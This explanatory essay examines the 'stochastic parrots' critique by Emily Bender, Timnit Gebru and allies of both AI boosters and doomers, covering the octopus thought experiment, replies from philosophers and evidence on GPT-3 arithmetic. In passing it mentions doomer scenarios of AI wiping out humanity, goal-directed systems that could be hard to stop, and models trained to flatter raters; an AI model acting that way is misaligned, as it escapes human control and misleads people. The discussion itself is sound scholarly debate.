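# The "stochastic parrots" critique of both AI doom and AI hype

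## The critics, the two camps they criticise, and the argument in outline

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means subject to chance, and the phrase expresses the view that such a program strings words together by their likelihood, with no grasp of what they mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds. Bender, Gebru and several allies later used this view to criticise two groups who usually regard each other as opponents: people who promise that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon bring enormous benefits, and people who warn that it may wipe out humanity. The critics argue that both groups make the same mistake about what the machines are.

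Bender made the claim at length in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a radio and podcast episode from October 2025. Bender said the "doomers" believe that AI is a thing, that it is imminent and inevitable, and that "it's gonna kill us all". The "boosters" agree, except that they think AI will solve everyone's problems. To Bender "these are the same position with just a different twist at the end", and doomerism is "another kind of AI hype", because warning that a system will kill everyone also implies that it is very powerful. The critics still hold this view. System Malfunction's *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026), a newsletter account of a June 2026 talk in Toronto, quotes a newer version from Bender, that there is "not a lot of daylight" between the two camps.

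That formula combines two separate charges. The first is that both camps expect very powerful AI soon. The second is about minds, which the formula doesn't mention, and a machine could in principle be powerful without understanding anything. The critics connect the two charges elsewhere. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe the fear of doom as a trope about "machines with minds of their own" and argue that AI hype ties a commercial goal to a popular fantasy of sentient machines. The critics therefore attribute exaggerated expectations of AI's power to the belief that it has, or will have, a mind, and much depends on whether that explanation is right.

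Bender and Hanna also dispute the phrase "AI is a thing". They call "AI" a marketing term that vendors apply to five kinds of automation: making decisions about bail or loans, classifying images or people, recommending content, transcribing and translating, and generating text and pictures. Calculators beat every human at arithmetic, they observe, yet nobody sells a calculator as AI. They worry that the shared label lets success in one kind of automation increase trust in another, so that a fluent chatbot could make people more willing to let software decide who gets social benefits. Bender put it more bluntly in a December 2025 *National Geographic* article, saying that when companies say AI they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). The label is loose, but that alone doesn't refute either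 camp, because the largest promises and the gravest warnings today mostly concern one family of systems, the general-purpose ones that companies build around language models.

### What a language model does

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define a language model by its training task, which is to predict how likely a token is, given the text around it. A token is a character, a word or a piece of a word. The chatbots work from the preceding text only. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The program assigns a probability to every token it has, and with invented numbers and whole words the result might look like this:

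| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 |
| mug | 0.20 |
| pot | 0.10 |
| sink | 0.04 |
| all other words together | 0.06 |

If the program draws at random by these weights, which is the stochastic part, about sixty runs in a hundred continue with "cup". The program then adds "cup" to the text and repeats the whole calculation. If "and" now has a probability of 0.50, the chance of getting "cup and" from the original sentence is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A page of output takes several hundred such draws, each depending on all the text before it.

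The probabilities come from a very long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called parameters. These are random at the start of training, so the predictions are too. The training procedure goes through a huge collection of text and compares each prediction with the word that actually came next. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the next word was "cup", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51; if it was "sink", the penalty is −ln 0.04, or about 3.22. After each batch of comparisons, the procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, without anyone writing in a rule that tea goes into cups.

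Claude Shannon proposed models of this sort in the 1940s. Older versions counted short word sequences and predicted the next word from perhaps five preceding words or fewer. Newer ones use far longer stretches of text, and they grew very fast. Bender and colleagues list BERT (2019) with 340 million parameters, GPT-3 (2020) with 175 billion, and Google's Switch-C (2021) with 1.57 trillion.

People mostly agree on this description of the basic training but disagree about what it amounts to. Bender's explanation on KQED starts from the word "word", which covers both a spelling or sound and what people use it to mean. Fluent speakers always meet the two together, so they forget the difference. On this view, a language model has only ever had the spellings.

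Companies now do much more to a model before they sell it. People compare pairs of answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Other training rewards it for results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. When the model outputs a web search or a command, surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text. Agent software repeats that loop, sometimes for hours, until the model's output marks the task as finished. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now reflect which outputs earned rewards in training as well as which words tend to follow others in human writing.

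The earliest version of the critics' argument covers systems "trained only on the task of string prediction", so additions to the language model matter for how far the argument reaches. Bender treats these additions as secondary and describes the language model as the core component of Gemini, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT.

### Who the critics are and what they have published

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who works on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The argument that language models don't understand language first appeared in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper written with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Bender and Koller were writing for other specialists, many of whom had begun to say that new language models "understood" or "comprehended" text. They argued that a system cannot learn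 meaning if it learns only from linguistic form, such as marks, sounds and strings of words, and they illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. They were also already warning that loose wording in research papers feeds exaggeration in the press.

The 2021 paper added that conclusion to a set of practical objections to building ever larger models. It argued that training takes energy and money, that the data sets are too large to document, and that they over-represent the views of people who already dominate the internet. It also warned that readers take fluent output for the considered words of somebody accountable. Late in the paper, it describes a language model as joining sequences of words by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". It did not discuss the risk of human extinction.

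The paper caused a crisis at Google before it was published. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led the company's ethical AI team. In late November 2020, according to Simonite, a reporter for *Wired*, the executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru asked for an explanation and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), told Kacholia that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. She also wrote to an internal group that documenting how few women Google hired was unlikely to change anything. The next day, by her account, Google fired her by email.

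Google's account is different. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (quoted in MIT Technology Review, 2020). He also said that the authors had submitted it to a conference before the internal review was finished, and that Gebru had made demands and offered to leave if the company did not meet them. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," Dean wrote in an email cited by VentureBeat. Both sides therefore agree that Gebru raised the possibility of resigning, but they disagree about whether she had resigned.

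Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and lost her own job in February 2021. Google had called Gebru's departure a resignation, but in Mitchell's case it said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell still appears on the 2021 paper, under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute has no bearing on whether language models understand anything, but it does mean that two of these critics are writing about a former employer when they discuss what technology companies want the public to hear.

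Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its director of research is Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had also worked on Google's ethical AI team and who became Bender's main collaborator. *The AI Con* grew out of Bender and Hanna's podcast, which began by accident in 2022 when a planned one-hour livestream mocking a long blog post by a Google researcher, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, needed two more sessions. By then the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" had spread beyond academia. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender read this as an attempt to diminish what it means to be human so that Altman's product would measure up.

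The critics also began to target claims about extinction in the same period. Bender's *Media*, a running list of articles and interviews, records two examples. In March 2023, Bender and her three co-authors on the 2021 paper issued a joint statement on an open letter that called for a pause in training the strongest models. That August, Bender and Hanna published an article in *Scientific American* asking readers to attend to real harm over "End-of-Humanity Hype", a phrase from its title. The charge against both camps therefore came about two years after the parrot image, and it needs premises that the 2021 paper did not supply.

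### Boosters and doomers

The critics use "booster" to mean someone who promises that AI will soon bring very large benefits. Their usual example is Altman, whom Bender and Hanna call an adman. Agüera y Arcas is another, because of that blog post. The investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that AI will save the world, clearly fits the description too.

A doomer is someone who warns that AI may wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. The example at Hanna's Toronto talk was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the present boom and who then spent a decade at Google. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the early doomers, has argued for some twenty years that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably destroy them. Hanna also names *AI 2027*, a scenario with two possible endings, including one in which everyone dies.

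The critics apply these labels to other people, and many of those they call doomers reject the word. Bender uses it for people with a high "p(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and then widens it to "the people who take that question seriously in the first place". In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer asked a forum of researchers, company staff and civil society groups for their p(doom), and the answers ran from 0 to 90 percent, according to press accounts that Bender and Hanna cite. Under the wider definition, someone who answered 2 percent after careful thought is also a doomer. The word is more useful in its narrower sense, for someone who actually warns of a catastrophe.

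Hanna adds that many boosters and doomers are the same people, or move in the same circles. There is some truth in this, since Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. But Hanna gave a poor example on KQED when she said that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, and has publicly criticised OpenAI since.

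### The argument in five steps

The critics never set their argument out as a numbered proof. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models handle linguistic form without understanding it, and without communicative intent, that is, without anything they are trying to convey.
2. Readers supply the missing mind. People are so used to language coming from somebody with something to say that they imagine such a somebody behind any fluent text. This is a case of anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting non-human things with human traits.
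3. The boosters' promises and the doomers' warnings both depend on that supplied mind. An artificial doctor or teacher would need to understand people, and a machine that turned on its makers would need to want something.
4. So both camps make one error about what these systems are. This is the shared-error claim.
5. The warnings also serve the sellers, because they make the product look mighty and draw attention away from the harm it does now.

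The second step is harder to dispute than the first, and it could be true even if the first were false, because people do attribute minds to programs that have none. In the 1960s, users did this with ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions.

The argument relies most on step 3, where "depend" is ambiguous. It may mean that people believe the promises and warnings because they imagine that the machine has a mind, or that the promises and warnings are false unless it has one. Step 4 follows only on the second reading, because a belief can be correct even if people hold it for a silly reason.

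The critics' own examples give a reason to doubt that the promises depend on machines having minds. Bender and Hanna accept that some machine learning is useful, such as modern spell-checkers and the image software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine closely. The question about the warnings is whether they require a machine that means or wants things as a person does, or only goal-directed behaviour, which keeps steering towards an outcome when circumstances change. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and one can lose to it without thinking it wants anything.

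Unlike the other steps, step 5 concerns who gains from the warnings, so the evidence for it has to come from companies, investors and lawmakers. It could be true even if the warnings were sound.

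## Why the critics say a text predictor neither understands nor intends

The 2020 paper by Bender and Koller is much more careful than the slogans that followed it. "Meaning" and "understanding" are vague words, so Bender and Koller defined each and then asked whether a system could acquire either from text alone.

### Meaning as a relation

People normally speak for a purpose, such as getting someone to open a window or finding out when somebody was born. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent, and it concerns things outside language, whether a real window, a bank balance or an imaginary kingdom. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pairs (e, i) for which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i.

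The same expression (e) can be paired with different intents (i). Someone who says "It's stuffy in here" may want the window open, which they could also ask for directly, or may be complaining about the landlord. On this definition, understanding means getting from e to i by working out from the words what this speaker is trying to convey on this occasion.

Standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context, helps listeners. For "It's stuffy in here", it is roughly that the air around the speaker is stale. Bender and Koller represent it with another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with its standing meaning s. Standing meanings must also connect to the world, for example by fixing what would make a sentence true. A listener who knows the language can get from e to s, but getting from s to the speaker's intent i takes knowledge of the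 situation and some guesswork about the speaker's state of mind.

The lecture slides of Bender (2025), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, use an exchange about the weather to illustrate the difference between standing meaning (s) and communicative intent (i). Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and a companion says yes. The first person concludes that the companion recommends the umbrella, and the companion objects, "I didn't say that." The standing meaning of the answer covers only the rain. Any advice came from reasoning about why a person would give that answer to that question.

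Both of these relations pair an expression with something that isn't language. A program trained only on form gets the expressions but never what they are paired with. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that it "has a priori no way to learn meaning". By "a priori" they mean that nobody has to test a particular model to know this. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

The data leave out half of each pair, but it is doubtful that this stops the learner from recovering that half. People wrote those texts while dealing with real windows and bank balances, so the patterns in their words come partly from patterns in the world. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a "reflection of meaning into the linguistic form", and that the reflection is useful. Much of the later dispute is about how good such a reflection can get before its difference from meaning stops mattering.

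Bender and Koller cite studies of children to answer the objection that children seem to learn a language by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound contrasts from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word when the adult who used it was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children but much weaker evidence about programs that process vastly more text by a different procedure. Applying them to programs assumes that language can be learned only the way children learn it.

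### The octopus on the cable

They illustrated the thesis with a story. A and B, both fluent in English, live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyperintelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English at first and can never visit the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

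Small talk goes well, since a pleasant reply to a remark about the sunset needs hardly any content. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but it has a record of how B responded to similarly worded messages, so it sends back something like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. If so, A has supplied all the meaning, by reading an opinion about catapults into a phrase that O picked because B used it often.

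Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help in making a weapon. Praise would not help A. To give a useful answer, O would have to connect the words with actual sticks and an actual bear and then come up with something new, and Bender and Koller think it would fail. The catapult scene explains why satisfying a listener proves little, and the bear scene is meant to suggest that O could not do even that indefinitely.

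The thesis therefore claims both that O has no access to meaning and that some exchange will sooner or later reveal this. The second claim separates the octopus from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which a man follows written rules for answering Chinese questions so well that nobody outside can tell he knows no Chinese. Searle's conclusion holds even if nobody ever catches the man. Koller, by contrast, said in an online discussion in 2020 that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the form-only learner, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate.

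Early evidence went against the behavioural claim as a forecast. Bender and Koller gave the bear scene to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and printed five continuations. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another advised strapping the sticks to one's chest. GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" either, and they wrote that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that only predicts text. GPT-3, also a pure LM, came out the same year as their paper. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct sums from it and, with some coaxing, reasonable advice about the bear.

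Bender replied that fooling A was never really the point, and that the story shows "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". The essay supports this. The bear scene was meant to show B's ability to cope with new situations, and half-remembered National Park Service advice doesn't show that. The essay adds, in the models' favour, that failures are weaker evidence than they look, just as successes are. A model's task is to continue text plausibly, and people write about black sheep far more often than their actual numbers would suggest, so a false continuation needn't mean that the model lacks the relevant information.

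But passing any particular test can't refute Koller's claim that there is some test a form-only learner will fail. Bender and Koller did name one result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. A translation program trained on separate text in two languages, with no paired sentences, would have to become as accurate as one trained on human translations. They then suggested that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can say the same about any task a machine succeeds at, and a thesis that can always be defended this way is no longer about what machines can do.

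Their one argument for a lasting limit on behaviour is that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument would be decisive against a learner that only memorises. But a program can add numbers without storing every sum, and whether a text predictor can learn such general procedures is a question to settle by examining models.

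### A program that never sees code run

The paper's other main example is the programming language Java, in which a program's meaning is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller write this meaning relation as J ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is a program and i is the function it computes. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and is then asked to run a program and give the result.

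Bender and Koller call this test "ridiculous" and "patently unfair", and say the unfairness is their point. Someone who has learned what Java means can work out what a Java program does, but the code alone doesn't contain enough information for a newcomer to learn how. Bender and Koller also describe a version in which a model is given English text and photographs unconnected to it, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

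The Java example is the clearest in the paper because nobody disputes what a program means, and for the same reason it shows most exactly where the argument can fail. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right answer for a particular input. A test stating that `add(3, 5)` must equal 8 is text, but it also gives an example of the code's intended behaviour, the half of the relation between code and behaviour that the learner was missing. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java this way, provided that a human developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. They counted this as partial grounding, their word for any link between language and something outside it.

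In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues worked out mathematically how much such tests can teach. Their imaginary learner can ask any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if it can label every expression so that two expressions share a label exactly when they share a meaning.

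If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and uses the first match as the label, so "2 + 3", "1 + 4" and "5" all get the same label. Merrill and colleagues proved that when an expression's value can change with context, as the value of a variable x does in a program, there are classes of languages for which no single program works for all of them.

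Human languages are full of words like "I" and "here", so this seems to support Bender and Koller, and Merrill and colleagues read their results as a sign of basic limits. But the proof concerns perfect labelling across a whole class of languages, so it doesn't rule out a very good approximation for English. In the favourable case, the learner finds out that "2 + 3" and "5" go together with no information about what five is, which is close to the distinction Bender and Koller wanted to draw.

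### The 2021 definition, clause by clause

A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender and colleagues stated the conclusion in the passage that made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous. They discussed a sample in which GPT-3, given a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, had produced further questions and answers in the same format and on topic, including a paragraph-long life of the group's supposed leader. They called such text "seemingly coherent". They argued that people recognise coherence by working out what the writer believes and intends, and that this text has no writer with beliefs or intentions.

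The paper argues that no communicative intent lies behind a language model's text, and that such text rests neither on "any model of the world" nor on a picture of the reader's state of mind. It argues this because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and the machine is not able to do that.

In October 2026 the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through the passage line by line because the phrase had become so contested that its meaning was no longer clear. Salvaggio (2026) is sympathetic and admits to being disoriented by the gap between the paper's text and people's accounts of it. The reading is useful because a sympathetic reader has no reason to invent difficulties.

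Salvaggio agrees with the paper that chatbots lack communicative intent. A person who writes to you has something to tell you, whereas a chatbot's text starts from your prompt, and any intent behind it belongs to the company that built the system. The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notices that this is shakier, because much of the data consists of people doing exactly that. The data contain traces of intent in the wording but not the intent itself, and Salvaggio compares this to how a dog can go to church but can't be Catholic.

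The claim that a language model has no "model of the world" can mean two things. It can mean that the model contains no internal structure that corresponds to how things are, a factual question about particular systems that researchers have since investigated by looking inside them. It can also mean that even if such a structure exists, nothing ties it to the actual world. Salvaggio reads the clause in roughly this second way. In this reading, a language model refers to how people talk, and the picture it forms is of its training text. Salvaggio thinks that letting the system look up whether a train has left would make it more useful but wouldn't change much about meaning, because the state of the train arrives as more text.

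That last step seems too quick. A railway clerk in a windowless office also learns about departures from text on a screen, yet the clerk's announcements are clearly about trains. The clerk has encountered trains before, and that may be the difference that matters. But then the argument depends on the system's history, not on whether its information arrives as text.

Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind "the hardest of the three" to accept, because training on people's preferences makes the text the product of an industry tuned to an imagined reader. The paper anticipated something like this in a footnote, which states that steering a model's output towards certain styles or topics isn't the same as communicative intent. The footnote distinguishes the two by whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, has accountability for the truth of the output. Salvaggio's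 own short version of the parrot keeps the point about accountability, describing "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability".

The passage ends with the image of a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender says the metaphor comes from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, and regrets that the noun brings to mind actual parrots, which surely have inner lives. Some object that models produce new sentences, which the word "stochastic" accounts for, since random draws make models parrot "but not verbatim". Bender also says that a model always works with the likely next word, so when the result is true or useful, "that's by chance".

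If a model gives "eight" a probability of 0.99 as the next word after "Three plus five equals", the answer is not a fluke in the ordinary sense. Bender presumably means that nothing in the procedure selects for truth, which is fair for a model that has only learned to predict text. It stops being fair once training rewards a model for correct sums or working programs, because the procedure then selects for correctness.

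### The reader's half of the argument

The critics also explain why readers find meaning in text that, on their view, a machine produced without any. Bender and colleagues point out that people who talk to each other rely on shared knowledge and on a running model of what the other person knows and wants. They do this even with absent strangers, as when someone reads an unsigned letter and starts to form an idea of who wrote it. Readers can't stop doing this with synthetic text, so they build a partial model of an author who doesn't exist. On this account, readers supply whatever meaning they find. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, the magazine writer Elizabeth Weil (2023) reports Bender's remark that people can now make machines that generate text mindlessly, "but we haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it".

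One case in the 2021 paper shows that reading intent into a program's fluent output can do damage even when there is a real author. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The translation software turned it into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police took the translation as what he meant and arrested him.

The psychological evidence for this half of the argument is strong and much older than chatbots. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a story of pursuit and fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews work of this kind and proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that comes from coherent, responsive sentences, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People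 may have this impression even when they know they are talking to a program. Grammar adds to it, since a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the place of a speaker. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends replacing such wording with descriptions of what people build and use a system to do, which leaves agency with the people.

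This half of the argument shows that the impression of a mind is poor evidence for one, because people would have the impression either way, but it doesn't show that no mind is there. Readers also project an author onto a letter from a friend, and they are right. The 2021 paper calls the reader's comprehension an "illusion" only if one side of the exchange has no meaning, a premise it takes from the argument about form. Freire and colleagues likewise say that the mismatch between impression and evidence doesn't imply that every psychological description of an artificial system is wrong.

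The opposite risk is that distrust of impressions becomes distrust of all evidence. In 2015 a panel discussed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, designed to be impossible without common sense. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the designers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. Morgenstern answered that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". She turned out to be right, because the puzzles contained unintended clues, and systems later scored above 90 percent while still failing other tests of understanding. But someone who answers this way every time a system passes a test can never learn that they were wrong to doubt it.

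### Could text be enough after all?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus story assumes that meaning is determined by reference, the link from a word to the thing it stands for. There are old reasons to doubt that. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, while "unicorn" refers to nothing and still means something. Piantadosi and Hill argue instead that a concept's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a long survey of the field, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples when summarising their view. People learn what a quark is by learning how "quark" relates to words like "proton" and "charge", not by having one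 pointed out, and text records relations of that kind.

This reply goes deeper than a counterexample would. If meaning consists in how a system's internal states relate to each other, then knowing its training data can't settle whether the system has any, and someone would have to examine those states. This directly contradicts the "a priori" in Bender and Koller's thesis.

Bender and Koller had anticipated this argument and ruled it out by definition. They wrote that meaning can't just be a relation between form and some deeper structure that is itself form-like, because that leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to people. They also argue that Wittgenstein's slogan "meaning is use" refers to how people use words in the world, not to a word's distribution in text. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, holds nearly the opposite view. In the theory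 of distributional semantics, a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. Manning told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "standard 20th-century" position, and a narrow one, though when asked to define meaning himself he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

If someone swapped the words "left" and "right" throughout a huge collection of texts, a model trained on it would learn a consistent set of relations, such as that the heart lies towards the right and that most people write with the left hand. It could reason about directions without a mistake, but if someone connected it to a steering wheel, it would turn the wrong way every time. Conceptual roles, the relations between concepts, provide much of what we call meaning, but they don't on their own connect words to the world.

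*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), a philosophical paper sympathetic to the idea that words get their meaning through inference, reaches a similar conclusion. Even on that view, a word's role includes its links to perception and action, such as the one a child makes when somebody points and says "this is a cat". So the view still requires some interaction with the world.

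Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) offer a different account of how words connect to the world. Most people know Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, and the Andromeda galaxy only through words. They can still refer to them because they belong to a community in which those words have a history that leads back to the man and the galaxy. *Agentic Large Language Models* sets out their argument that language models, whose training text comes from the same community, may inherit reference in much the same way. On this account, O's word "bear" may refer to bears even though O has never met one.

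This reply has two limits. First, reference alone wouldn't have saved A from the bear. Someone can refer to Andromeda without knowing anything useful about it, just by using the name for whatever astronomers use it for. Second, Saul Kripke, whose 1970 lectures made the idea of inherited reference famous, thought that a person who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. If Kripke is right, a machine without intentions can't join the chain, so whether a machine can refer depends on whether it can intend. Defenders of inherited reference would have to show that something weaker than an intention, such as a reliable habit of using the word as others do, is enough.

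Specialists disagree about whether a model trained on text alone could understand language. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, about half accepted that it could, in some non-trivial sense. This split does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, but it shows that the field lacks the consensus their confident "a priori" might suggest.

### Images, feedback and running code

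A simpler problem is that the argument assumes a system trained only on form, and most current systems aren't. Bender and Koller allowed for such cases. They wrote that a model trained on text together with another kind of data can conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent the speaker's intent. They mentioned photographs, and records of conversations that show whether the exchange succeeded, including the listener's eye gaze or signs of stress. They called this "an exciting avenue of research".

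For programming languages, Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies to the leading systems. Their Java example was about a model that never sees code run, but the leading systems are rewarded in training for writing programs that pass tests. This training supplies samples of what programs do, which are samples of what programs mean by Bender and Koller's own definition. Human-built training software interprets the tests, which meets the requirement in their reply about unit tests.

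Images are a less clear-cut case. A model trained on captioned photographs gets real information about which words go with which sights, and it could pass the test with the jumping dogs. In the 2025 interview, Bender allows that there may be some mapping between text and image in a model but warns that people will take it for more than it is. The warning is sensible, but it differs from the position in the 2020 paper because it makes the question one of degree.

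Human ratings are even harder to classify. A rater's preference for one answer over another is evidence of whether the answer served its purpose, much like the success signals Bender and Koller had in mind. But raters may reward flattery as readily as a correct guess at what the asker wanted, so their ratings are a noisy guide to intent. Salvaggio describes the process as grounding a model in a person outside it, who encourages one set of responses over another.

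None of this shows that current models understand. Without the premise, the proof that they can't fails, and whether they do depends on evidence about what they have learned.

### Understanding without intending

The word "parrot" combines two denials, that the machine understands and that it intends. Bender and Koller's 2020 definitions make these easy to separate, because understanding means recovering someone else's intent from their words, while intending means having an intent of one's own. Suppose a house's control system receives the remark "It's stuffy in here" and opens the window when the speaker is hot, but drafts a letter when the speaker has been quarrelling with the landlord. If it responds correctly across enough varied cases, it recovers intents from expressions and so meets the definition of understanding, which doesn't require the system to want anything. A tourist who says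 three half-remembered words to a waiter, by contrast, has a communicative intent but understands almost nothing of the reply.

The new training on photographs, test results and ratings bears on whether a system can work out what people mean. It has much less to do with whether the system has something of its own to tell them, so the critics' position is stronger on intent. Salvaggio hesitates over the claim about the reader's state of mind, but not over the one about intent.

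Communicative intent is harder to define. In the 2021 footnote, the critics propose accountability as the test, and they are right that it matters, because a reader who acts on false text needs somebody to hold responsible. But accountability fails as a test of what a program is. The footnote's criterion is whether the system "or the organization deploying the system" is accountable, so if an airline commits to honouring whatever its chatbot promises, the chatbot passes without any change to its parameters.

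The critics sometimes also deny that models have an inner life. In the interview, Bender says that people hear "stochastic parrot" as meaning that a model "has no inner life, which is true", and that this is what the phrase means. That may well be correct. But neither of the relations M and C includes inner life, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system, and the arguments about form give no reason to deny or assert it.

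Those arguments also do not settle anything about goal-directed behaviour. A communicative intent is an intent to convey something to someone, and the chess program steers towards checkmate without one. The case against understanding is directly relevant to a promise like the artificial doctor, but a system with no communicative intent could still be hard to stop.

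## What studies of language models have found since 2021

Since 2021, researchers have been testing the parts of the parrot description that concern what language models can do or what happens inside them. Other parts are true or false by definition, so experiments can't test them.

### Sums and chance

The most exact prediction is in an appendix to the 2020 paper, where Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth turned into a story. Bender and Koller thought that to do a sum, a system has to interpret words into an external world, in this case "the world of arithmetic", and that a pure language model has only the words. They did not attribute the failures to GPT-2's small size.

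GPT-3 also got sums right in systematic tests, as it had for Gwern Branwen. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave the model 2,000 problems of each kind, each preceded by some worked examples. It got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones, but only about 9 percent of the five-digit ones. They then searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from not carrying a one, which looks more like an error in calculation than a failure to recall a memorised answer. The prediction about "any pure LM" was therefore wrong, although the skill was at first unreliable on longer numbers.

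Bender later made a broader claim about chance. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. A Magic 8 Ball shows one of twenty stock replies whatever the question is, so shuffling the questions would make its replies no less accurate. The same shuffle would make nearly all of GPT-3's answers to three-digit addition problems wrong. Those problems had 1,999 possible totals, and even always guessing the most common one, 999, would have been right about once in a thousand tries.

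The remark is easier to defend as a claim about what training selects for, but that claim implies nothing about how often the output is right. Bender also doubted that giving a model good documents to work from would help, because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Documents do help when they contain the answer, but the output may still not match them.

A TIME profile quotes Bender as saying that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data". Whether she is right depends on what "in" means. Most of the three-digit sums used to test GPT-3 weren't written out in its training text, but the pattern of addition was implicit in the sums that were.

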